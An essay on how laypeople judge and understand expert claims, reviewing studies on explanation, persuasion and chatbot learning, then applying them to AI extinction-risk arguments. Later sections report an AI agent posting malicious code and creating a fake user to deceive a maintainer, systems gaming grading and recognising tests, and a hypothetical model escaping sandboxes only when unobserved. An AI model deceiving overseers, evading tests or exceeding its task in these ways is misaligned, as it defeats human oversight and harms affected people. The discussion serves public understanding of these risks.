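In 2012, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues asked people without medical training to read arguments for medical claims. The claims were fictitious, so that readers would know as little as possible about them beforehand. Some texts were full of technical terms, while others put the same arguments in everyday words. After an easy text, readers agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgment of it more, and were less inclined to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the *easiness effect*.

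*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which Scharrer's team gave 73 Germans a booklet about a friend with health questions, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each of the four questions came with a published article, two from sources for specialists and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. After reading the press articles, readers agreed more with the claims, felt more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed an expert.

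Scharrer's group then asked whether easiness still matters when readers already have an opinion. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), 43 German students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change each read four short texts. Two attributed climate change to human activities (methane emissions and clearing forests), and two to natural causes (the Sun and the Earth's orbit). One text of each kind was easy and the other difficult.

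On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated authors' credibility at 4.33 when the text was easy and 3.49 when it was difficult. Their confidence in judging the claim from what they already knew was 3.95 after an easy text and 3.28 after a difficult one. Easiness accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in credibility and 15 percent of the variation in confidence, excluding variation explained by other factors in the design. But easiness made a difference only for claims that fitted what the students believed. When a text blamed the Sun, their ratings were equally low for both versions.

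These results support Grundmann's view that laypeople's certainty is a poor guide to whether they should override an expert. Their certainty depended partly on vocabulary, which doesn't affect whether a claim is true. An earlier study from 2019 is more worrying because it found the easiness effect even when the source was obviously not credible.

It is less clear that the confidence was *false*. Nobody tested whether the readers had understood the texts or could tell good arguments from bad ones. A reader who can follow an argument has more information to judge by than one who gets stuck on the jargon, so she may be right to be somewhat more confident. The students were not very confident either, since 3.95 is just below the middle of the scale. Their wish to find an expert and rely on her judgment was only slightly weaker after an easy text (4.28) than after a difficult one (4.63). In both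 cases, they most wanted to get more information and then decide for themselves.

Scharrer's team found that the effect shrank, but did not disappear, when they warned readers that the topic was very complex or made them aware that the claim was controversial. A doctor who explains a treatment in plain words could therefore add that her explanation leaves out most of what a doctor needs to know to choose between treatments.

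### Feeling that you understand

People can feel that they understand something before anyone has explained it to them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain them.

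Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the idea to politics in 2013. According to their abstract, which Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people who had to explain in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and more moderate in their views. People who only listed reasons for their preferences showed neither change.

If this were right, it would support Jäger and Malfatti's claim that an authority can help someone who wrongly thinks his beliefs fit together by showing him that they don't, as Socrates did with Euthyphro. Fernbach's result suggested that asking "how would that work?" is a good way to start, and that it also makes people more reasonable.

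Later studies have not replicated the second part. Crawford and Ruscio's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021) reports three attempts to repeat the experiments, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. None of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT, a project that records replications, lists another failure from 2023, in which Walker and colleagues found that people's positions were *more* extreme when they set out their understanding of a policy. People asked to explain a policy may still learn that they understand it less than they thought, but it would be a mistake to expect their politics to change as a result.

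The feeling of understanding can also come from other people. In Sloman and Rabb's *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), people read about invented phenomena, such as a rock that glows without any source of light. They rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon than when they read that scientists did not yet, though they received no explanation in either case. The four online experiments had nearly 700 volunteers (Brown University, 2016). Fullerton, Sloman and Chan found the same pattern in China in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

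In one experiment, Sloman and Rabb also told participants that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, and the effect disappeared. This suggests that people were partly reporting what they could find out if they wanted to. That is a fairly sensible way to think about medicines for someone who can easily ask a pharmacist. But these experiments measured only how well people *felt* they understood, and that feeling rose although they had learned nothing about how the phenomena worked. Someone who takes an expert's word may therefore not notice that he lacks her understanding, which makes him less likely to ask for it.

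### Four hundred words on global warming

Ranney and Clark (2016), in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, measured what people could explain as well as how they felt. They first surveyed 270 park visitors and college students in San Diego. About 80 percent accepted that the planet is warming, and 77 percent that humans are largely responsible. But only 12 percent mentioned that gases in the atmosphere trap heat. Nobody gave the central part of the explanation, which is that the Earth absorbs visible sunlight and gives off the energy as infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb, so the energy leaves more slowly.

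Most of these people held a true belief about the climate without understanding why it is true, as Hardwig would expect. About 74 percent also gave a false explanation, naming damage to the ozone layer as a major cause of warming. They were right that warming is happening but might still have supported the wrong remedy.

Ranney and Clark then wrote a 400-word explanation that takes less than two minutes to read. They asked people to explain global warming in writing before and after reading the text, and scored the answers. One experiment had 80 psychology students at Berkeley, and another had 38 adults recruited online, 28 of whom returned for the final test. That test came an average of four days later for the students and five and a half days later for the adults.

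| Measure | Before | Just after | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' explanations (0–9) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Students' ratings of their own knowledge (1–9) | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Students' acceptance of global warming (1–9) | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Adults' explanations (0–9) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Adults' acceptance of global warming (1–9) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The students' explanations improved much more than their ratings of their own knowledge did. Students who rated themselves higher also tended to explain better, with a correlation of about 0.5. The easy text seems to have given the students some understanding and a fairly modest rise in confidence.

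This is good evidence for Boyd's claim that people can gain understanding by being told things, at least when the explanation is simple. Explaining something in your own words is one of the abilities on Hills's list, but it is also the easiest to fake, because the readers had recently seen a model answer. A student who remembers that "infrared light leaves more slowly" will score well even if she could not use the idea for anything else. Walters would say that she may still be at the copying stage.

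Later tests give a better idea of how much people remember. In another of Ranney and Clark's experiments, 63 high-school pupils had 45 minutes of teaching about the mechanism, spread over three days. Some also learned six important statistics about climate change, while the others learned six unrelated ones. Three days later, the average score had risen from almost 0 to about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. After 34 days, pupils who had learned the climate statistics still scored 0.8 points higher than at the start, compared with only 0.3 points for the others. The statistics may have helped by giving pupils something to connect the mechanism with. Even so, people can forget most of an explanation they seem to have absorbed within five weeks.

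Other studies also found that people learn from explanations, though they measured less. *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2024) tested plain-language summaries of psychological research on 2,041 German speakers. Some summaries included extra information about a type of research database that scientists jointly update. People who read this information answered more questions about such databases correctly. This shows that they took in what they read, but not that they could apply it.

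Rotman, Weber and Perkins concluded from three experiments in *Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (2020) that a basic understanding of the greenhouse effect is "integral" to believing in global warming. Such an understanding may well help to persuade doubters, but it can't be necessary for belief, since four out of five people in San Diego believed in global warming and almost none of them could explain it.

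### Why a change of opinion is a poor measure

Ranney and Clark also changed people's opinions without explaining anything. They asked 38 adults to guess seven climate statistics, including how many scientists agree, and then gave them the true figures. Acceptance of global warming rose from 6.4 to 6.8, at least as much as it had after the 400-word explanation. People's ratings of their own knowledge fell from 5.2 to 4.2, presumably because their guesses had been so far off.

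In a further experiment with 104 students, cherry-picked statistics made participants less accepting of global warming. People's views can therefore change after a good explanation, a list of facts or a misleading list of facts. To find out whether an expert has helped people understand, we have to ask them about the subject, not just whether they now agree with her.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a human or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

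The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. Coaching the debaters did not significantly improve their results. The AI systems normally wrote about 294 words at a time, compared with the debaters' 54, and lost their lead only when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

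The extra words contained more claims. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a restricted one. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 percent.

People also said they had learned more from the unrestricted AI systems. When the systems had to be brief, people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were both dropped by almost 12 points. But feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was making more false claims than usual.

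A person who feels that she has learned a lot from a conversation may therefore have learned several falsehoods. This counts against Lackey's suggestion that laypeople who can't tell which expert is more reliable should look at who explains better, because people in these conversations gave high ratings to whoever supplied the most material. Supplying so much material also fits badly with Jäger's idea of understanding, which emphasizes how much each reason counts. Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour leave little time to weigh any of them. A Socratic authority might make three claims and spend the rest of the conversation discussing what they show.

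Still, Hackenburg and colleagues did not test what people understood, so some participants may have come away with a much better grasp of the policy. The study can't distinguish people who changed their minds because they saw the force of a good argument from people who gave in because they were presented with so many facts.

Most of the change did not last. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In a separate experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. These results don't show whether people lost any understanding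 they had gained, because someone can remember an argument and later decide it was weaker than it had seemed.

### Learning from chatbots

The people in the persuasion experiments had not asked for an explanation, but many people now go to a chatbot for one. Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants on whether asking a chatbot gives people shallower knowledge than searching the web.

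Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several studies. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn about planting a vegetable garden so they could advise a friend. The second gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a chatbot-style summary. People who used summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and wrote shorter advice that was more like everyone else's.

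Other people then judged the advice without knowing where it came from. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 of them found the advice that followed chatbot use less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

Melumad and Yun think the difference arises because people who search the web have to find and combine sources themselves. This supports Zagzebski's view that a person's own mind has to do the work of understanding. People who compare five websites about tomatoes also get some practice in deciding which reasons to take seriously, a decision already made for people who read a summary.

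But the experiments measured depth indirectly, and unoriginal advice can still be good. Two hundred people might all sensibly advise a friend to check the soil, choose a sunny spot and water regularly. The experiments did not test whether people who had searched the web could work out why lettuces were dying. The results also do not support the fear that easy summaries cause false confidence, since the people who used them thought they had learned less. Scharrer's readers seem to have reacted the opposite way, perhaps because they were judging a claim, while Melumad and Yun's participants were looking back at how much they had done.

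Besides summarising, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, which brings it closer to the kind of authority that Jäger and Malfatti describe. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with web search and found that learners had richer exchanges with the chatbots but did not learn more overall. However, the experiment had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a small or moderate difference.

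Research on students is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* summarises four large reviews from 2025, which found that chatbot use tends to go with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials, in which a total of 955 students either used chatbots as personal learning aids or were in a control group. The chatbot users scored about half a standard deviation higher on knowledge tests, enough to move an average student past 70 percent of the control group.

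The review rates the certainty of that average as very low, and estimates that a new trial could find anything from a substantial loss to a very large gain. How people use a chatbot probably matters more than whether they use one. A nursing student who asks it to test her on drug interactions has to do some of the work Zagzebski has in mind, but she may do very little of it if she asks for a summary the night before an exam.

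### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies gave some people an expert's verdict alone and others the same verdict with her reasons, then tested both groups on new cases some weeks later. Ranney and Clark came closest, but everyone in their explanation experiments received the explanation, and the researchers asked participants to explain global warming again rather than to apply what they had learned. A better question would have been why desert nights are so cold. Someone who understands the mechanism can work out that dry air lets infrared light escape more easily because it contains little water vapour, a greenhouse gas.

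The missing experiment could use the pharmacist's advice about grapefruit. One group would hear only that people who take simvastatin should avoid grapefruit. A second group would also hear the explanation that grapefruit blocks an enzyme that breaks the drug down. A third would hear the advice and a passage about the drug's history, as long and readable as the explanation, to test whether people do better just because they spend more time on the subject.

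Six weeks later, the researchers would describe a patient who switches to another drug, explain how the body gets rid of the new drug, and ask everyone whether she can eat grapefruit again. People who understood the reason for the rule could work out the answer, while people who remember only the rule would have to guess. The researchers should also include a case that the explanation does not settle, such as a patient who takes three other medicines, where the sensible answer is to ask a pharmacist.

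If the second group did best on the new drug and was just as willing to ask about the harder case, Jäger and Malfatti would have strong evidence that explanations give laypeople something belief transfer does not. If its members answered the harder case without asking and got it wrong, Grundmann's warning about confident laypeople would apply to people who really had understood something. If the groups did equally well on everything, a busy pharmacist would have little reason to explain.

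The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose 30 percent of people who heard the bare advice could answer the question about the new drug, and 45 percent of those who also heard the reason. The researchers would need about 160 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In Ranney and Clark's online experiment, 10 of the 38 adults did not come back for the last test. At that dropout rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 220 people for each group.

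## Where does this leave people who accept AI risk conclusions without grasping the arguments?

Many people believe that advanced AI is dangerous because someone better informed told them so, much as a man taking simvastatin avoids grapefruit because his pharmacist told him to. The pharmacist could explain her advice in one sentence, but the argument about AI is longer, experts disagree about it, and companies keep some of the evidence secret.

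### A four-step argument

The conclusion at issue is that there is a serious risk that people will lose control of advanced AI systems for good, and that many or all of them could die as a result. The usual argument for it has four steps:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are far more capable than people at most things that matter, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
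3. Developers will find it hard to detect this.
4. Once a very capable system is acting on such a goal, people will find it hard to correct or stop.

A "goal" here is just whatever a system reliably acts to bring about, so the argument does not assume that AI systems have feelings.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar argument on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. It supports the first step partly with the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, so human ability was not a natural stopping point. Bensinger and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion than the one above. They think human extinction is the *expected* outcome if companies build such systems with anything like today's methods.

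The steps depend on one another. If developers could easily detect a wrong goal, they could retrain the system before releasing it. If the system were not very capable, people could switch it off. Suppose someone thinks that step one is 80 percent likely, and that each later step is 50 percent likely if the steps before it are true. She should give all four steps together a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. If researchers then found a fairly reliable way to detect wrong goals, she might lower her estimate for step three to 10 percent, and her total would fall to 2 percent. Someone who had taken the original 10 percent figure from a researcher would have to ask for a new one.

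Grasp of the argument comes in degrees:

| Level of grasp | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Repeat that experts think AI could kill everyone. |
| Steps | Name the four steps and say how they lead to the conclusion. |
| Reasons | Explain why someone would believe each step, such as how training could produce a wrong goal. |
| Weight | Say which step is weakest and how a new finding should change their confidence. |

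A person can understand some steps of the argument better than others. A programmer may know a lot about how training goes wrong but never have thought about why a government might fail to shut a system down.

### Warnings with and without reasons

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. They said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, several of the same researchers signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories listed what they feared, including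 loss of control and extinction, but did not explain why these might happen.

Short statements are useful because people who disagree about the steps of the argument can sign them together, which shows the public that many well-qualified people share a worry. But a reader who accepts such a statement learns only the conclusion, without the reasoning behind it.

A bare number can also mislead people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a case from September 2026. After Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios explains that such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but people outside heard it as if an aircraft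 maker's head of safety had given one-in-ten odds of disaster. An expert with epistemic empathy would have expected this and explained what the number was based on.

Paul Christiano gave his reasons when he warned of an AI takeover in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and developed a widely used method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things, and that people would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as possible.

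Christiano's main reason supports step two. Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and Geoffrey Hinton explained that training rewards a system for scoring well, which is different from rewarding it for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a British government safety evaluation. It posted malicious code on a public website to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the code was reasonable.

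*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he covered the other steps too. He said that AI could go from moderate effects to "superhuman" ones in a few months, that systems can notice when someone is testing them, and that a system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and confuse the public about who was to blame.

A listener who followed all this could explain why a system might end up with the wrong goal, but he would still have to rely on Christiano to tell him whether the chance of a takeover is 5 percent or 50 percent. Christiano's number has also changed. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* quotes him in 2023 giving a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover, without a three-year limit. Someone who adopted that figure should presumably now adopt the higher one, but he cannot judge whether the change was justified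 unless he knows which steps Christiano became more confident in.

Reasons may also persuade people who are not persuaded by a list of worried experts. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes how a firm that tests political messages first tried telling people to worry about catastrophic risks because others had issued warnings. The firm concluded that this failed to make a plausible case. But the same people supported all six AI policies it asked about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

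### How many people accept the conclusion?

Most Americans accept some version of the AI risk conclusion. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a late September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from the same month, in which 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant, and 26 percent called it moderate. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

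These polls measure agreement, but people can agree for very different reasons. Quinnipiac also asked what worried people more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. A woman who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus has a reasonable worry, but it doesn't depend on AI systems having unintended goals. Like the people in San Diego who blamed the ozone layer for global warming, she might support the wrong remedy, because keeping AI away from terrorists would not stop a system that acts against its own developers.

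The Future of Life Institute (2025) came closer to testing what people grasp. It found that just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer could accurately assess its ability to avoid being shut down. Steps three and four depend on these two AI abilities.

Accepting the conclusion also seems to have little effect on what else people think. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jäger and Malfatti might say that these voters hold a belief unconnected to the rest of their belief system. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, offers the simpler explanation that a danger stays theoretical until people see its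 effects in their own lives.

Political loyalty probably matters as well. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could hear the same arguments, so the gap suggests that many people are following whoever they already trust. President Trump, for example, has dismissed the warnings.

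### What do AI experts know about the argument?

Not everyone who works on AI knows the argument either. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) wrote to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got answers from 111, most of them academics. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63 percent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or only heard of it. Instrumental convergence, one of the main reasons for believing step four, is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well (the abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it).

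Experts who knew less about such ideas also tended to worry less. Field asked how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

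The evidence for this is fairly weak. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (about 0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. Experts who read a short warning about AI during the survey did not change their views significantly. Knowing a term is also different from grasping the idea. About half of the experts agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some of them must have accepted the idea without knowing the term for it.

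Experts also reach very different conclusions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99 percent, Hinton, who puts it at 10 to 20 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that most researchers are not, and quotes one who worries about how people use much less intelligent systems. A layperson therefore cannot get a single number by deferring to "the experts", but she can still learn something from them. If she gives two-thirds of the weight to experts who put the risk at zero and one-third to experts who put it at 15 percent, she ends up at 5 percent, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

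### Is anything wrong with the layperson's belief?

A nurse might hear Christiano's opening sentence on the news and believe it, though she could not name any of the four steps. On Zagzebski's account, her belief is justified because he has spent years on the subject and she can conscientiously judge that he is more likely to be right than she is. If she had doubts because her chatbot makes silly mistakes, she should let his belief replace those doubts.

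The track-record argument is harder to apply here, because nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers. Researchers do have records on related questions, such as how quickly AI systems would improve, but those bear mainly on step one. The nurse therefore has better grounds for taking a researcher's word that AI will become very capable than that people will be unable to stop it.

Jäger would point out that she doesn't understand the issue, since she cannot weigh any of the reasons. He would also object to discarding her doubt about the chatbot. Many people share it, since most find AI only modestly useful, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A Socratic authority could ask her what the same chatbot could do two years ago. She would then see that she was right about the mistakes, but step one depends more on how fast they are disappearing.

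The nurse might also believe that computers only do what programmers tell them. This clashes with step two, and she may never have compared the two beliefs. Jäger and Malfatti would want an authority to point out the clash and help her resolve it. The authority could explain that developers do not write out a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They reward outputs that score well, and they get whatever behaviour produces high scores.

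Croce would first ask what the nurse needs. If she only wants to know whether to take the subject seriously, a true belief is enough, and Christiano has served her as an authority of belief. In Croce's example, a child with a poisonous mushroom needs someone to say "stop" before explaining anything, and Christiano likewise began with the warning. But unlike the child, the nurse isn't about to do anything dangerous, so she has time for the explanation.

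Keren holds that laypeople mainly need to understand who has authority on what. On this view, a layperson who accepts AI risk conclusions without grasping the arguments should know that Christiano is a better guide to how training can go wrong than to how governments would react. She should also know that someone can be very good at building AI systems without having studied their risks, which many people in Severin Field's survey had not done.

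None of these philosophers has to say that the nurse is wrong to believe Christiano. Jäger thinks deference can be appropriate for people who are clueless about a subject. He would instead complain that a researcher who could have helped her understand, but gave her only a number, left out the more important part of his job. That complaint is unfair to the people who signed the 2023 statement, because they were trying to raise an alarm, not to teach.

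On the accounts that emphasise understanding, the nurse would be making a mistake if she gave up a good reason merely because an authority disagreed with her. She would also be wrong to mistake her belief for understanding, for example by telling a colleague that his objection was silly when she had no idea how to answer it. But she could correct either mistake and still believe, on Christiano's word, that AI is dangerous.

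### Who should explain the research?

Christiano does research and explains it, so he counts as an expert whether experts exist to serve laypeople or to advance their field. The organisers of the Hinton Lectures evidently think others can do both. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) describes the aim as bringing leading AI safety researchers to a public audience.

Not every researcher is as good at this as Christiano. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Croce would advise researchers who explain things badly to stay in the laboratory, but this works only if someone else can explain their research. Interviewers sometimes can. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) questioned Christiano for 99 minutes on a podcast and drew out a concrete story of how AI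 systems might overthrow a government, as well as Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. But interviewers can only ask about what they have heard of. Often only a few people inside AI companies know the newest results, and if they stay silent, nobody else can explain those results.

These people also face the problem of whom to trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn about human extinction mean it, while 26 percent thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful.

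A good explanation helps with this only up to a point. A listener who sees why rewarding high scores can produce the wrong goal does not need to trust the speaker about that. But she still has to rely on someone's report that the Claude agent invented a second user. This is a good reason to want evidence and explanations from people who do not work for the companies.

### A model that misbehaves less and suspects more

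Suppose an AI company tests a new model in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that it has deliberately made easy to escape. The new model escapes in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 40 percent for its predecessor. But it also remarks more often than its predecessor that it might be in a test.

The nurse believes that AI is dangerous, but she can't tell from this belief whether the news is good or bad. She might decide that less misbehaviour means less danger, or she might hear that the model suspects it is being tested and conclude that it is plotting something. If the company rated the risk from the model as low, she could defer again, this time to the company, but she would not know how far that rating depended on tests like these.

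Someone who grasps step three can see that one finding affects how much the other is worth. Suppose the company might have built either of two models. Model A breaks out of its sandbox in 4 percent of scenarios, whether or not it suspects a test. Model B breaks out 40 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If B suspects a test in 90 percent of the test scenarios, it will break out in 40 percent of the remaining 10 percent, which is 4 percent of all the scenarios, so it gets the same score as A. In real use, if B suspected nothing, it would break out ten times as often as A.

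This doesn't show that the company has built model B. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Researchers can look for a difference by comparing scenarios where the model voiced suspicion with those where it didn't, although it may also suspect a test without saying so. For now, the low rate is good news, but it is weaker evidence of safety than the same rate from a model that never suspected anything.

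In his Wednesday lecture, Christiano made the general point, reported by Gibbs, that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for, so a test may not show how they will behave once people are using them. Unlike someone who remembered only the coin flip, a listener who understood this could work out roughly what the company's two results meant without asking Christiano.

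### Evidence that researchers may not share

An expert may be unable to explain her evidence because she has agreed to keep it secret. In October 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This matters for step one because faster progress leaves less time to solve the problems in the other steps.

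METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

A reader who accepts METR's conclusion cannot judge how well the evidence supports it. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have read it differently, and outsiders have no way to find out.

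Jäger could hardly blame METR for this, since METR cannot explain what it has promised not to reveal. It did the next best thing by listing important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its word. It is harder to decide whether to blame Anthropic. If it is dangerous for AI to speed up AI research, it may also be dangerous to publish details that help others do it. But secrecy also protects Anthropic from its competitors, and readers cannot tell which motive mattered more.

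Brinsa gives an example of what readers can miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Someone who trusted the public version probably gained a true belief, but would have been surprised to learn how close to two the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

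Such secrecy limits how well outsiders can weigh the evidence on some steps of the argument, especially on how fast AI is improving. It interferes much less with their understanding of the argument. For example, they can understand why a system that can recognise tests is hard to test without seeing Anthropic's confidential data.

### A voter, a legislator and someone changing career

A *voter* has to decide how much AI matters compared with other issues and which candidate would handle it better. She can take most of what she needs on trust, but it helps if she understands enough of step two to tell which danger a policy addresses. Suppose one candidate promises longer sentences for criminals who use AI, and another promises that independent experts will test new models before companies release them. Only the second policy does anything about systems whose goals differ from what their developers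 intended. A voter who knows only that "AI could kill us all" might think either candidate's policy addresses that danger.

A *legislator* has to decide what a testing law will require. A draft might allow a company to release a model if it misbehaves in fewer than 5 percent of test scenarios, and Model B would pass. A legislator who grasps step three would ask whether companies must also report how often a model suspected a test. Engagious's messages included another popular idea, that companies should have a "kill switch" for a crisis. Step three is a reason to ask who would notice the crisis in time, and step four to ask whether the system could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

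The legislator has staff and can call expert witnesses, so she doesn't need to understand the mathematics of training. But she does need to understand enough to ask good questions, because witnesses mostly answer what they are asked. Unlike a voter, she can also do something about secrecy, by requiring companies to show the removed evidence to regulators in private.

Someone who changes career to work on AI safety may be staking years of her life on the argument. People on the internet forums where many safety researchers discuss their work have long debated how far newcomers should defer. In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis argued for a great deal of deference. He distinguished how likely a claim seems from your own reasoning from how likely you should think it is, all things considered, and held that the second should generally follow the experts. Buck Shlegeris,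 in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), accepted that people often have to take claims on trust, but advised them to keep track of which steps in an argument they have not checked. Neel Nanda's *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) describes how stressful he found the pressure to work everything out for himself. He thought that people could do useful work before they had done so, but that having their own views helps with research.

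Lewis's distinction is useful to other people as well. The day after Christiano's podcast interview, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that it had added to his sense that AI could transform the world within months. He mentioned Christiano's qualifications and said that Christiano's words "carry considerable weight". This was a reasonable response, and Häggström also passed on Christiano's reasons. But a newcomer who treated the two men as independent witnesses would count part of Christiano's opinion twice. She could avoid this if Häggström also said how things looked to him before he heard Christiano.

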